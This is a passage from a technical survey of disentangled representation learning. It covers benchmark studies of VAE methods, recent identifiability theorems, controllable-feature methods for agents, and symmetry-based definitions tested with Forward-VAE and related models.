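The methods' penalties act on noisy samples from the encoder's distributions, but researchers usually use the means of those distributions as the latent state. The study found that stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of the samples, as intended, but generally raised that of the means. The main exception was the version of DIP-VAE that directly penalises correlations between the means.

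Unused dimensions can produce this effect. Suppose one dimension's mean is always a hundredth of another's. The means are perfectly correlated, because correlation ignores scale, but noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides almost all of that correlation in the samples. A low total correlation during training therefore does not guarantee that the means people read are independent.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to over 14,000 networks, eight data sets and seven metrics in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, and reached the same main conclusions. They also found that the metrics disagree systematically. Some disagreements arise because the metrics define disentanglement differently, and others because they use different methods to estimate which dimension carries which factor. Whether one network is rated more disentangled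 than another can therefore depend on the metric.

All this evidence comes from small, mostly synthetic images whose factors vary independently and uniformly. Such images should suit the methods, and an agent's camera images would probably be harder. Locatello and colleagues also tested only one architecture and did not vary the number of latent dimensions or the optimiser.

### Whether separation helped a later task

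A common argument for disentanglement is that a later learner should need fewer examples, because each property it needs is in one place. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from the latent state. Some were logistic regressions, which use weighted sums of the latent dimensions, and others were gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The researchers divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. A ratio near 1 means the classifier was almost as accurate after 100 examples as after 10,000.

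Higher disentanglement scores were not reliably associated with higher ratios. On 3D Shapes, however, networks with better MIG and DCI scores did give the trees an advantage at 100 examples. Trees split on one latent dimension at a time, so they can benefit most from separated factors.

The researchers point out that the ratio can favor an inaccurate classifier over a more accurate one. A classifier that is 30% accurate with both 100 and 10,000 examples has a perfect ratio of 1, while one that improves from 70% to 90% has a ratio of only 0.78. Some capacity-annealed networks looked efficient for this reason.

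Networks with higher disentanglement scores also supported more accurate predictions on the dSprites data sets and, to some degree, on 3D Shapes. But some of the disentanglement metrics may partly measure how much information the latent state holds, and more information would improve predictions whether or not the state was disentangled.

Locatello and colleagues warn against reading too much into the negative result. Their networks did not reliably separate the factors, so networks trained with labels might still show a benefit. They also tested only one kind of usefulness and did not study interpretability or fairness. But they did establish that claims of a benefit need their own evidence. They knew of no earlier work that compellingly showed disentanglement to be useful, and where others had used beta-VAE successfully, it was unclear whether disentanglement was the reason.

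### Theorems that recover factors by assuming more

One reply to the theorem is that real methods and real images are not arbitrary. For example, Zietlow and colleagues studied a PCA-like bias in the VAE methods. Theorems published in 2026 go further and state conditions that guarantee recovery.

A small change in one factor shifts each pixel's value by some amount, and the list of these shifts is a direction in the space of images. The main assumption in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) is functional orthogonality, meaning that the directions of any two factors are perpendicular at every point. Two directions are perpendicular if multiplying their lists pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero.

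The blurry spot satisfies this assumption. A step to the right brightens the spot's right edge and darkens its left, and a step up does the same to the top and bottom, so the products cancel. But the two diagonal directions are also perpendicular to each other. Orthogonality alone does not distinguish (a, b) from (u, v), so the theorem needs an assumption about the distribution of the factors too. Simon and colleagues give two versions:

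- The factors are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian. Linear ICA has the same condition. The example of the rotated spot violates it, because both of its factors are Gaussian.
- The factors may depend on each other, but each has a bounded range and every combination of values can occur. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for instance, but a heated room on a mountain is possible.

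If the spot can go anywhere in a square field, every horizontal position occurs with every vertical one. The diagonal coordinates, which are the sum and difference of these positions, do not combine freely, because the sum reaches its maximum only in one corner, where the difference is zero. The theorem therefore selects the horizontal and vertical positions. If the field were a diamond, the diagonal coordinates would combine freely, and the theorem would select them instead. For an agent in a maze, the recovered factors could depend on the floor plan.

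The theorem also requires the process that generates images from factors to be smooth and invertible. A further technical condition is that any turning of the directions as several factors change together must already show up when the factors change one at a time.

A user can check only part of this. It is possible to measure whether a trained decoder has perpendicular directions, though this takes a lot of computation for large images. That measurement doesn't show whether the factors a person has in mind also act in perpendicular directions. The positions of a lamp and an object might not, if both move the same shadow. Simon and colleagues say that orthogonality should define a meaningful factor rather than be a property to verify in a data set. A user also can't confirm that all combinations of the factors occur without already knowing the factors.

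Simon and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the one by Locatello and colleagues, because Locatello and colleagues had allowed for this kind of added assumption. Simon and colleagues nevertheless present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible.

Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, invertible networks that learn a probability distribution, on synthetic data with three, six or nine known factors. Flows trained without the orthogonality penalty fitted the data but did not recover the factors, while those trained with it often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent.

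They also removed the orthogonality bias from beta-VAE by letting its encoder output more flexible distributions, while keeping the pressure towards independence the same. Averaged over ten seeds, DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes. This agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' test with tilted Gaussians.

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, applied the same orthogonality penalty to photographs of celebrities. Nobody knows the true factors of a photograph, so they tested only whether separate training runs find the same features. Users can check this without labels by training a model twice and comparing the features. On 28 × 28 pixel images, two runs of their flow shared about 121 features on average. Tuned VAE methods with 32 latent dimensions shared at most 16, and flows without the penalty shared none.

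Repeatable features need not match the factors a person would name. Principal component analysis reproduced 653 components on the same photographs just because of how it works. At the penalty strength that gave the most repeatable features, Galperin and Köthe's flow scored 0.07 for DCI disentanglement on dSprites, compared with 0.25 for beta-TCVAE. On 3D Shapes, the flow scored 0.52 and beta-TCVAE 0.42. The flow also has difficulty with data that fall into separate classes.

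A third approach, used in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026), is to look for factors around one image at a time. The method needs the probability density of the data and a rule for measuring distances between nearby images, which could come from a trained encoder. From these it computes a matrix that describes how the log-density curves around the image, with a correction for the curvature of the space. The local factors are the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions it only stretches. They are unique, apart from order and sign, if their eigenvalues (the amounts of stretching) all differ.

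Both eigenvalues are −1 for the spot with two standard Gaussian factors and ordinary distances between positions. Because they are equal, the method does not favor (a, b) over (u, v). If the vertical position had a standard deviation of 2, the eigenvalues would differ, at −1 and −0.25.

A user who has the density and the distance rule can check for ties, but the exact density is usually unavailable for camera images. Cunningham also writes that the calculation takes too much computing power to be practical for typical pretrained encoders. In tests with about 32 synthetic sources and a known density, the method recovered the sources almost perfectly, but it failed when samples lay too far from the chosen image. Because the result is local, the direction that means "further right" may differ from one image to another.

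Other theorems rely on sparsity, the assumption that each factor affects only some of the observed variables. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) requires the learned model to have no more dependencies between latent dimensions and observed variables than the true process has. It also assumes the process is nonlinear enough for the data to reveal those dependencies. A user can count the dependencies in a trained decoder but not in the unknown process. Sparsity also may not help with position, because in the grid x and y can each affect every pixel the square can reach, so a list of affected pixels does not distinguish them.

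*DSReg* (2026) applies sparsity without a decoder. It builds on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), world models that predict latent states instead of pixels. Earlier theory guaranteed recovery of the true factors without reconstruction only up to an unknown rotation, like the one that turns (a, b) into (u, v). DSReg resolves this rotation by looking for the latent dimensions with the sparsest dependencies. It assumes that the factors' dependency patterns differ enough and that no effects cancel each other exactly. Checking either assumption directly would again require knowing the true factors.

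Locatello and colleagues encouraged researchers to move beyond unlabelled still images and named three promising sources of extra information: images grouped by something they share, order in time, and interaction with the world. For the moving spot, separate controls for right and up would settle the question quickly, because pressing "right" would change only a, not b.

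## Learning features an agent can control one at a time

Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017) hypothesized in *Independently Controllable Features* that an agent can control some of the factors behind its observations one at a time. If so, the agent can find those factors by learning what it can control, and they based a method on this idea. Later that year, *Independently Controllable Factors* developed the method further. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018) strengthened the hypothesis in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, proposing that an agent can control most factors independently.

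The hypothesis does not require the features to be statistically independent. An agent can change x without changing y even if its habits make the two correlated. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) argues that this suits the concepts people use. Tables and chairs, for instance, tend to appear together, so a method that assumes independence makes a false assumption.

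### One policy for each feature

The method starts with an ordinary autoencoder, whose K latent dimensions the papers call features. For each feature f_k, the agent also learns a policy π_k that should change f_k and leave the other features alone. The agent learns the features and policies together because it starts training with no information about what the factors are or how to control them.

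Selectivity measures how well an action a achieves this for feature k. If s is the current observation and s′ the next one, then

sel(s, a, k) = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σ_j |f_j(s′) − f_j(s)| ].

This is feature k's share of the total change, and E is an average over the observations that might follow. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the latent state for the square on the grid is (x, y). A step to the right changes it by (1, 0), so the first feature has a selectivity of 1/(1 + 0) = 1. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees and the decoder rotates it back, the same step changes the latent state by (0.71, 0.71), and each feature has a selectivity of 0.71/(0.71 + 0.71) = 0.5. A step up changes the state by (−0.71, 0.71), which also gives 0.5. Both codes have the same reconstruction error, but the original code has higher selectivity.

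The two values differ because the formula adds up the changes along each axis. The step has length 1 in both codes, but its changes add up to 1 in the original code and to 1.41 in the rotated one. A code that is off by 10 degrees has a selectivity of 0.85. Selectivity therefore rises steadily as the code turns towards the agent's controls, so training can follow its gradient to align them.

The full loss combines selectivity with reconstruction:

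E_s[½ ‖s − g(f(s))‖²] − λ Σ_k E_s[Σ_a π_k(a|s) sel(s, a, k)].

Here f is the encoder and g is the decoder. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is each feature's average selectivity under its own policy. With the code (x, y), one policy can press "right" and the other "up", so the two selectivities add up to 2. With the rotated code, they add up to 1, so the loss is higher by λ.

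Reconstruction is still useful because selectivity is a ratio and does not measure how much information the state holds. If one feature changes by 0.001 and the others do not change, its selectivity is 1. The reconstruction term also trains the encoder to represent things that the agent cannot change.

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Sample an observation from the environment.
2. Adjust the encoder and decoder to lower the reconstruction error.
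3. For each feature, adjust the encoder to raise that feature's selectivity under its policy.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the same selectivity.

The agent needs no reward from the game, since each policy's reward is its selectivity. Policies learn by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely if its reward was above a baseline and less likely if it was below. Suppose the policy for x starts by choosing all four moves equally often. "Left" and "right" have a selectivity of 1 and "up" and "down" have 0, so the average is 0.5. With this average as the baseline, training makes the two horizontal moves more likely.

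This version does not distinguish raising a feature from lowering it, so the researchers often used directed selectivity, which drops the absolute value from the numerator so that a policy has to raise its feature. *Independently Controllable Features* used the logarithm of selectivity in its basic formula, and the researchers tried several other variants in the later papers.

### A square and two digits

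On the 12 × 12 grid, the agent had four moves and the autoencoder had four features. After training with directed selectivity, two features tracked y and two tracked x, with opposite signs within each pair. Each policy had converged to one direction. A plain autoencoder also reproduced the pictures but did not learn x and y as separate features.

This latent state is modular but not compact, because it holds each coordinate twice. A step to the right raises one copy of x and lowers the other, so neither copy can reach a selectivity of 1. If the two copies have the same scale, each has a selectivity of 0.5. Rotating both pairs of features by 45 degrees would halve that to 0.25, so the objective still favours the separated code.

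Training also worked when the environment ignored the agent's choice or replaced it with a random move, with a probability of up to 0.5. The only reported change was a smaller learning rate. Training can still work because noise reduces the difference in selectivity between the two codes without eliminating it. For example, if half of all presses of "right" trigger one of the four moves at random, 75% of presses still lead to a horizontal move. The undirected selectivity for x then averages 0.75 in the code (x, y), compared with 0.5 for every move in the rotated code.

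Bengio and colleagues also tried a grid with eight actions, including two identical "down" actions, a diagonal move, and actions that raised or lowered the square's colour value. Each policy quickly concentrated on one effect, and each feature came to respond to one specific action. The policy for moving down could use either of the two identical actions, because both had the same selectivity.

*Independently Controllable Factors* also includes a harder test without the reconstruction term. Each image showed two handwritten digits from MNIST, one always odd and the other always even so that the encoder could tell them apart. The agent had eight actions, four for moving each digit, and the encoder had to find four coordinates, the horizontal and vertical positions of the two digits. Each coordinate had at least one feature that tracked it almost linearly.

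Learning was slower than with reconstruction, but selectivity alone was enough to find positions in raw pixels. The agent controlled everything that moved, which is the most favourable case. The formula also doesn't explain why the features were nearly linear, since x³ would have the same selectivity as x.

### Naming a factor with a vector

Learning one feature per factor requires choosing the number of features in advance, as the survey *State Representation Learning for Control* (2018) also notes. Each feature must also refer to the same property of the same object in every scene, which is easy with one square but not in a room where the furniture changes. Bengio and colleagues connect this to the binding problem in neuroscience, the question of how a brain represents a red circle and a blue square without confusing them with a red square and a blue circle.

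*Independently Controllable Factors* therefore replaces the number k with a vector φ, called a factor embedding. In a room with a light switch, φ would act as a name for the light, and its policy would operate the switch. One step of the method works like this:

1. The encoder turns the observation into a latent state h.
2. A generator network takes h and some random noise and outputs a set of candidate vectors φ.
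3. The agent picks one of them and acts according to the policy for that φ.
4. The encoder turns the new observation into h′.
5. A function A compares the actual change, h′ − h, with φ.

In most of the 2017 experiments, A was exp(−‖h′ − h − φ‖²/(2σ²)). This is 1 when the change h′ − h equals φ and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows, at a rate set by σ.

A good match is not enough, because several candidates may match the same change. The method therefore compares the chosen factor with the alternatives. The 2018 score is

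S(h, φ) = E[log(A(h′, h, φ) / E_φ′[A(h′, h, φ′)])].

The denominator is the average match over all factors φ′ that the generator might have produced. This type of score is called contrastive.

For example, suppose the generator produces four factors equally often. If each has a distinct effect, A is close to 1 for the chosen factor and close to 0 for the others. The ratio is 1/(1/4) = 4, and the score is log 4, or 1.39 nats. If two of the factors move the agent right and two move it left, the ratio is 2 and the score is 0.69. If all four do the same thing, the score is 0.

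The average score is a lower bound on the mutual information between φ and h′, given h. This mutual information is how much an observer who knew the starting state would learn about the agent's chosen factor from seeing the outcome. Thomas and colleagues derive the bound from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which expresses a KL divergence as the highest value that any scoring function can reach. Any particular choice of A therefore gives at most that value.

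The 2018 experiments estimated the denominator from 256 or 1,024 sampled factors, including the chosen one. The ratio then cannot exceed the number of samples, so the score with 1,024 factors is at most 6.93 nats. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) describes the same limit for a closely related estimator. This limit hardly matters in a small maze, where an agent can do only a few distinguishable things.

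Unlike the original formula, the new score encourages factors to have different effects but not to use different latent dimensions. Mutual information is the same under any invertible transformation of the latent state, so by itself it cannot distinguish (x, y) from the rotated code. The Gaussian version of A does not distinguish them either, because rotating h, h′ and φ together preserves every distance between them.

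### Directions and predictions in MazeBase

The researchers tested the continuous version in MazeBase, a set of small two-dimensional games. The agent was a red circle in a 64 × 64 pixel image and could go anywhere except onto orange blocks. Besides the four usual moves, it had a second "up" action and a diagonal move down and to the left. The researchers gave the latent state only two dimensions so they could plot it.

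After training, the changes in the latent state formed four main clusters, one for each direction. Both "up" actions fell into the same cluster. The diagonal move formed no significant cluster of its own because "down" and "left" already accounted for its effect. The method therefore grouped actions by their effects. The latent states formed a regular grid with a gap where the block stood, and a person could read the agent's position from the grid.

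It is less clear whether each latent dimension carried one coordinate. In two dimensions, the generator's last layer pushed the factors towards the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Neighbouring corners lie in perpendicular directions from the origin, so horizontal and vertical moves can have separate directions. But a step towards any corner changes both latent dimensions, as in the rotated code. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues write that this work had limited success in fully aligning its learned grid with the true one. A person could still find the direction for x by pressing "right" and watching how the latent state moves.

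The researchers also used the latent state to predict the result of several moves. Each action changed it by about the same amount wherever the agent stood, so they added the corresponding changes to the current latent state and decoded the sum into a picture. This amounts to a very simple world model in which the transition model is addition.

Running the calculation backwards gives a plan, but not the order of the moves. If the latent state were (x, y), going from (2, 5) to (4, 4) would require a change of (2, −1), or two steps right and one down. Each of the two demonstrations is a single illustrated example.

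Addition also fails in a maze when a block stops the agent. The action "right" then has no effect, but a model that always adds the same change would predict that the agent passes through the block. Thomas and colleagues say they allowed only permissible moves in the clustering experiment to keep the plot clear.

The 2018 paper also covered factors that take several actions to change. Each φ represented a three-step policy, and another network used h and φ to predict the latent state after those steps. The researchers measured this network's error only in the latent space and trained a decoder alongside it to show its predictions. In their illustrated example, the prediction matched the agent's actual final position.

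In another example, on a 4 × 4 maze, the agent followed a policy of moving two squares down and then toggling a switch repeatedly. When a random exploratory action moved the agent off the switch, it returned. A person could reasonably interpret this φ as representing the switch.

### Failures in training

Thomas and colleagues found the method hard to train and call their learning algorithm unstable. The generator often collapsed, producing only a few of the possible factors, and did so consistently in the maze with the switch. Policies that should have remained random often settled on a single action. The system had many parts, so it had many hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. Some networks with two inputs ignored one of them until the researchers combined the inputs by multiplication.

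The objective penalises collapse, since a generator that produces only two distinct factors can score at most 0.69, compared with 1.39 for four. So at least part of the problem seems to lie in the optimisation, which Thomas and colleagues say they need to understand better. They also suspect that requiring independent control may separate the features too strictly.

The published results are mostly plots of trained models, without disentanglement scores over many runs, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does. This is a serious gap because Locatello and colleagues' results for still images depended heavily on the random seed.

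*Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later applied the same pairing to an easier problem, in which the state factors are already separated and only the behaviour has to be learned. It trains each component of a skill to affect only one factor.

### What control leaves mixed

The most serious conceptual limit is the treatment of factors the agent cannot change. Suppose the latent state is (x, y, b), where b is the background's brightness, and b increases by 1 on its own while the agent steps right. The change is (1, 0, 1), and the selectivity for x falls from 1 to 0.5. Shrinking b to a tenth of its scale would raise the selectivity to 0.91, and leaving b out would restore it to 1. The selectivity term therefore encourages the encoder to discard factors that change independently of the agent, and only the reconstruction term counteracts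 this.

Sawada (2018), in *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World*, found this effect in practice. He reimplemented the method in 24 × 24 pixel scenes where obstacles moved at random. The features tracked the agent's coordinates well, with absolute correlations between about 0.84 and 0.97. But the reconstructed images showed the agent without the obstacles, while a plain autoencoder reconstructed both. Sawada had chosen λ to keep as many objects as possible in the reconstructions while still separating the agent's coordinates.

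This omission is a serious problem for an agent that has to avoid the obstacles. Sawada added a second encoder and decoder for them, and in a game where collisions sent the agent back to the start, agents with the combined model reached the goal in fewer steps. But one network could end up reconstructing objects meant for the other. To prevent this, he first trained the agent's network alone, because it tended to ignore obstacles.

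Factors that stay fixed during a game cause a different problem, because selectivity depends only on changes and cannot detect when the encoder has mixed such a factor into another feature. Suppose w is the position of a wall that moves only between games, and the encoder outputs (x + w, y, w) instead of (x, y, w). A step to the right changes either state by (1, 0, 0), so selectivity is equally high for both. But nobody could work out the square's horizontal position from x + w without knowing w.

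Some factors also move together. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a taxi game in which the passenger can move only with the taxi. Consider a single road, with t for the taxi's position and p for the passenger's. The selectivities for one step of the taxi are as follows:

| Latent state | Taxi empty | Passenger on board |
|---|---|---|
| (t, p) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (t, p − t) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

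Storing the passenger's position relative to the taxi looks better than storing the passenger's absolute position when the passenger is on board, and worse when the taxi is empty. The two selectivities add up to 1 in every case, so if driving is the only way to change either position, the original objective scores both codes equally.

*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* suggests refining the criterion to look for variables that an agent can control without directly influencing most others, while allowing indirect effects through the controlled variable. The passenger's movement would then count as a consequence of the taxi's. But the selectivity formula treats every change alike, so a method would need some model of causes to tell direct effects from indirect ones.

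The factors also depend on which actions the agent has. According to Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, two controllable factors, x and y, are enough for a grid with moves up, down, left and right. A similar world where the agent turns and moves relative to the way it faces has three, because the agent's orientation becomes a factor and determines whether "forward" changes x or y. An agent facing north may have to turn before it can move east, so a policy that looks only one step ahead may be unable to change x.

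*Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for experiments that reveal fixed properties of physical objects without changing them. One experiment measures the gravitational force on an object, which depends on its mass m, and another measures the force in an electric field, which depends on its charge q. The theorem concerns minimal representations, in which each experiment uses only as many latent numbers as its result requires.

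If a researcher can run the gravitational and electric experiments both separately and together, every minimal representation separates the mass m from the charge q. If the researcher can run the electric experiment only together with the gravitational one, the representation (m, m + q) is also minimal, and it keeps the charge mixed with the mass however much data the researcher collects.

The 2017 and 2018 papers contain no comparable guarantee that their features match the true factors. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* later proved that recorded actions can identify the factors if each action affects only a few of them. The proof also requires, among other conditions, that the actions have sufficiently varied effects and that no factor influences another within the same time step. If the pattern of effects is not distinctive enough, the theory describes which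 factors may remain mixed.

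## A proof that symmetries cannot be learned from still images

The papers on controllable features trained a latent state to follow an agent's controls, but did not formally define the intended result. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposed a definition based on the ways a world can change. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) then proved that still images alone do not contain enough information for learning a representation that satisfies this definition.

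### Defining separation by what changes

Higgins and colleagues use the example of an object on a grid. The object can move in four directions and step through colours arranged in a circle. If it leaves the grid at one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. A move to the right changes the object's horizontal position but not its vertical position or its colour. They call such changes symmetries, a term from physics, because the object stays the same object.

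These transformations form a group, which means that doing one after another gives another transformation in the set, doing nothing is in the set, and every transformation has an inverse that undoes it. A group action specifies the effect of each transformation on each state. For instance, with ten columns numbered 0 to 9, "right" takes column 3 to column 4 and column 9 to column 0.

Let f be the map from the true state w to the latent state, by way of the picture. The map is equivariant if, for every transformation g and every state w,

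f(g · w) = g · f(w).

On the left, the object moves and then the encoder processes the new picture. On the right, the encoder processes the old picture, and a latent version of the move is applied to the result. This latent version is a transition model, so equivariance requires its predictions to be correct.

Under this definition, a representation is disentangled if f is equivariant and the latent state splits into parts such that each independent kind of transformation changes only its own part. If each latent move is also linear, meaning that it multiplies the latent state by a matrix, the representation is linearly disentangled.

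The parts need not line up with single latent dimensions, so the mixed code (x + y, x − y) satisfies the definition even though neither number alone gives x or y. A step right always moves the latent state along one diagonal, and a step up moves it along the other.

In other cases the definition rules out a separation that seems natural. Turning a book 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result if the order is reversed. Rotations about the three axes therefore aren't independent, so one part of the latent state has to represent all 3D rotation.

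The definition also depends on which transformations count as basic. Suppose the grid has ten columns and ten colours. "Move right" and "change colour" are independent, but so are "move right while changing colour" and "change colour". With the second pair, the latent state stores the colour minus the column instead of the colour. Higgins and colleagues regard position and colour as the natural split and assume someone supplies it, though they hope agents can discover such splits by acting.

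### The same pictures from different worlds

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an object that can be red, green or blue. In one world, an action changes it from red to green, green to blue, and blue to red. In another, the same action cycles through the colours in the reverse order. Still images of the two worlds show the same three colours, so a method that learns only from these images must produce the same encoder and the same latent action for both. Whichever colour it predicts after red, it will be wrong about at least one of the worlds.

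In the theorem on statistical independence, different factors produced the same pictures. Here both worlds have the same factor, colour, and differ only in what the action does.

With three colours, the two cycles differ only in direction, so swapping the names of the "next" and "previous" actions would turn one world into the other. More colours allow larger differences. Four colours can form six cycles, or three if direction doesn't matter. Red and blue are neighbours in some of these and two steps apart in others. Ten colours can form 362,880 cycles.

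Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated plane where a ball moves up, down, left and right and wraps around at the edges. Still images do not show the wrapping, because the set of possible images would be the same if the ball stopped at solid walls instead. The researchers trained the capacity-annealed version of beta-VAE on still images, and it recovered the ball's two coordinates but not what the actions do to them.

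Quessard, Barrett and Clements got the same result on a 10 × 10 version of this world in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments* (2020). The image model had four latent dimensions but used only two, and it laid out the positions as a flat grid. The positions actually form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because both coordinates wrap around.

They also replaced each picture with a list of 100 numbers, in which a single 1 marked the ball's position. Unlike pictures of neighbouring positions, these lists never overlap. The image methods now found no structure, while a method that used the actions still recovered the torus. So the flat grid had come from the overlap between pictures, which happened to match the ball's possible moves except at the edges.

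### One matrix per action

The coordinates x and y cannot give a linear description of the wrap-around plane. A linear move on a single number multiplies it by some constant a. Ten steps to the right return the ball to where it started, so a¹⁰ = 1, and the only real solutions are 1 and −1. Multiplying by 1 never moves the ball, and multiplying by −1 only switches between two positions.

Two numbers are enough for one circular coordinate, because its ten values can be points on a circle, spaced 36 degrees apart. Column 0 becomes (1, 0), column 1 becomes (0.81, 0.59), and each step to the right rotates the pair by 36 degrees. The tenth step returns it to (1, 0), so the edge needs no special rule. The plane has two circular coordinates, so it needs four latent dimensions.

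Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built Forward-VAE to learn such a description. It is a VAE with one learned matrix A for each action, and it trains on transitions, each of which consists of a picture, the action taken and the next picture:

1. Encode both pictures as latent states z and z′.
2. Multiply z by the matrix of the recorded action.
3. Add the squared difference ‖Az − z′‖² to the usual VAE loss.

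The loss therefore trains the encoder and the transition model together. After training, the matrices approximated the expected rotations. But the researchers had built in much of the separation, since each matrix could change only one of the two pairs of latent dimensions. One referee in the paper's NeurIPS reviews (2019) called this a strong inductive bias and would have preferred a method that learned the whole matrix.

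Quessard and colleagues removed that restriction. They built each 4 × 4 matrix from six rotations, one for each pair of dimensions, and learned all six angles. A penalty on every angle except the largest pushed each action toward a single rotation. With the penalty, "up" and "down" rotated one pair of dimensions by 36 degrees in opposite directions, and "left" and "right" did the same to the other pair. Without it, the model still learned the torus, but the actions mixed all four dimensions. Recorded actions were therefore enough for the model to learn how the world moves, but it also needed a penalty favoring simple matrices to learn a readable latent state.

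A second world had eight actions, six that rotated a teapot and two that cycled the background through five colours. The same method represented the rotations in three dimensions and the colours in two others, as the definition requires.

Rotations also help with long predictions. A free matrix that shrank the latent state by 1% at each step would reduce it to 37% of its length after 100 steps, whereas a rotation preserves length exactly. On a 5 × 5 wrap-around grid, Quessard and colleagues compared their models with one that predicted the next picture directly from four latent numbers and the action. Over 20 seeds, the direct model's errors grew fastest, and the model with the separation penalty made the best long predictions. This is evidence that separation can help a world model, though the test world was built entirely from exact symmetries.

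### Comparing Forward-VAE with image methods

As a practical test, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained classifiers to infer an action from the latent states before and after it. Disentangled states generally worked better than entangled ones. The simple (x, y) code from still images did better than Forward-VAE's four-dimensional code with few training examples, but worse with many.

The referee found this reversal unintuitive, but the geometry may explain it. In the (x, y) code, a step to the right changes x by the same amount everywhere except at the edge, so a classifier can learn the main pattern quickly but needs more data for the exceptions. The circular code has no exceptions, but the same step changes each of the two numbers in opposite directions on opposite sides of the circle, which is harder to learn at first.

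Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020), in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, compared Forward-VAE with six image methods in the wrap-around plane. For each trained encoder, they searched for the rotation matrices that best predicted the next latent state. The prediction errors below are relative to the typical distance between latent states, and all figures are averages over three runs:

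| Method | Prediction error | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-VAE | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| VAE | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Capacity-annealed beta-VAE | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| FactorVAE | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The prediction test favours Forward-VAE, which was trained on almost the same objective. A flat grid fails the test at the edges, however well it records the ball's position. More surprisingly, the DCI scores suggest that the image methods often failed to give x and y separate dimensions. Rotated grids could explain this, since little in a VAE's training favours the horizontal and vertical axes here. Forward-VAE has the lowest MIG because it stores each coordinate in two dimensions, which the MIG penalises.

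### What still images can reveal

Images can reveal the values of the factors even though the theorem holds. In Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' experiment, the image model found x and y. They then trained a separate network on recorded transitions to learn what each action does to those coordinates, and the two models together satisfied the definition.

This works because any encoder that gives every world state its own latent state is compatible with any set of moves. Higgins and colleagues construct each move's effect on the latent state by decoding that state to find the world state, making the move there, and encoding the result. One encoder can therefore serve both colour worlds, and only the transition model has to differ. The theorem is about that transition model, which makes it less surprising than the paper's title suggests, since still images don't show what a move does.

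If the moves must be linear, the encoder also has to fit the moves. For example, an encoder that places four colours at 90-degree intervals in the order red, green, blue, yellow cannot represent the cycle red, blue, green, yellow as a rotation.

The NeurIPS referee raised a related objection, that the definition may ask too much. If the encoder and the effects of actions can be learned separately, it isn't clear why a disentangled encoder should have to distinguish between worlds with the same states. It doesn't have to for someone who only wants to read the ball's position, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model predicts that the ball will wrap around or stop.

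### Walls, keys and other broken symmetries

Many ordinary actions, such as eating food or breaking a vase, are not symmetries because they have no inverse and so cannot belong to a group. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) proved that an agent's actions form a group exactly when every action is possible in every state and has a single inverse that works from all states.

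The second condition fails more often than one might expect. In a maze, an agent can undo a step to the right by stepping left. But if a wall blocked the step, the agent stayed where it was, and stepping left would take it somewhere new. So "right" has no single inverse, even though every move in such a maze is reversible.

Dean and colleagues measured how much a wall complicates the description by counting the action sequences that have different effects. A 2 × 2 wrap-around grid has four. Adding one wall raises the count to 26 if blocked moves do nothing, and to 59 if they are unavailable. A pushable block on a circular track also breaks the group structure, even though the agent can always get back to where it started.

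Some recent methods keep symmetry where it holds and relax it elsewhere. *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón, 2026) uses groupoids, which are like groups except that a transformation can apply in only some states. Its agent learned faster than a standard one in large environments with strong partial symmetries. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) reports better generalisation in worlds that combine symmetric and non-symmetric features, including the first-person 3D game VizDoom.

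### Video without action labels

Video shows which states follow one another, even if nobody recorded the actions. In the four-colour world, this reveals which colours are neighbours. In the three-colour example, though, it may not reveal which cycle is correct. If the agent presses both "next" and "previous", every colour sometimes follows every other, so the order of the frames is consistent with both cycles.

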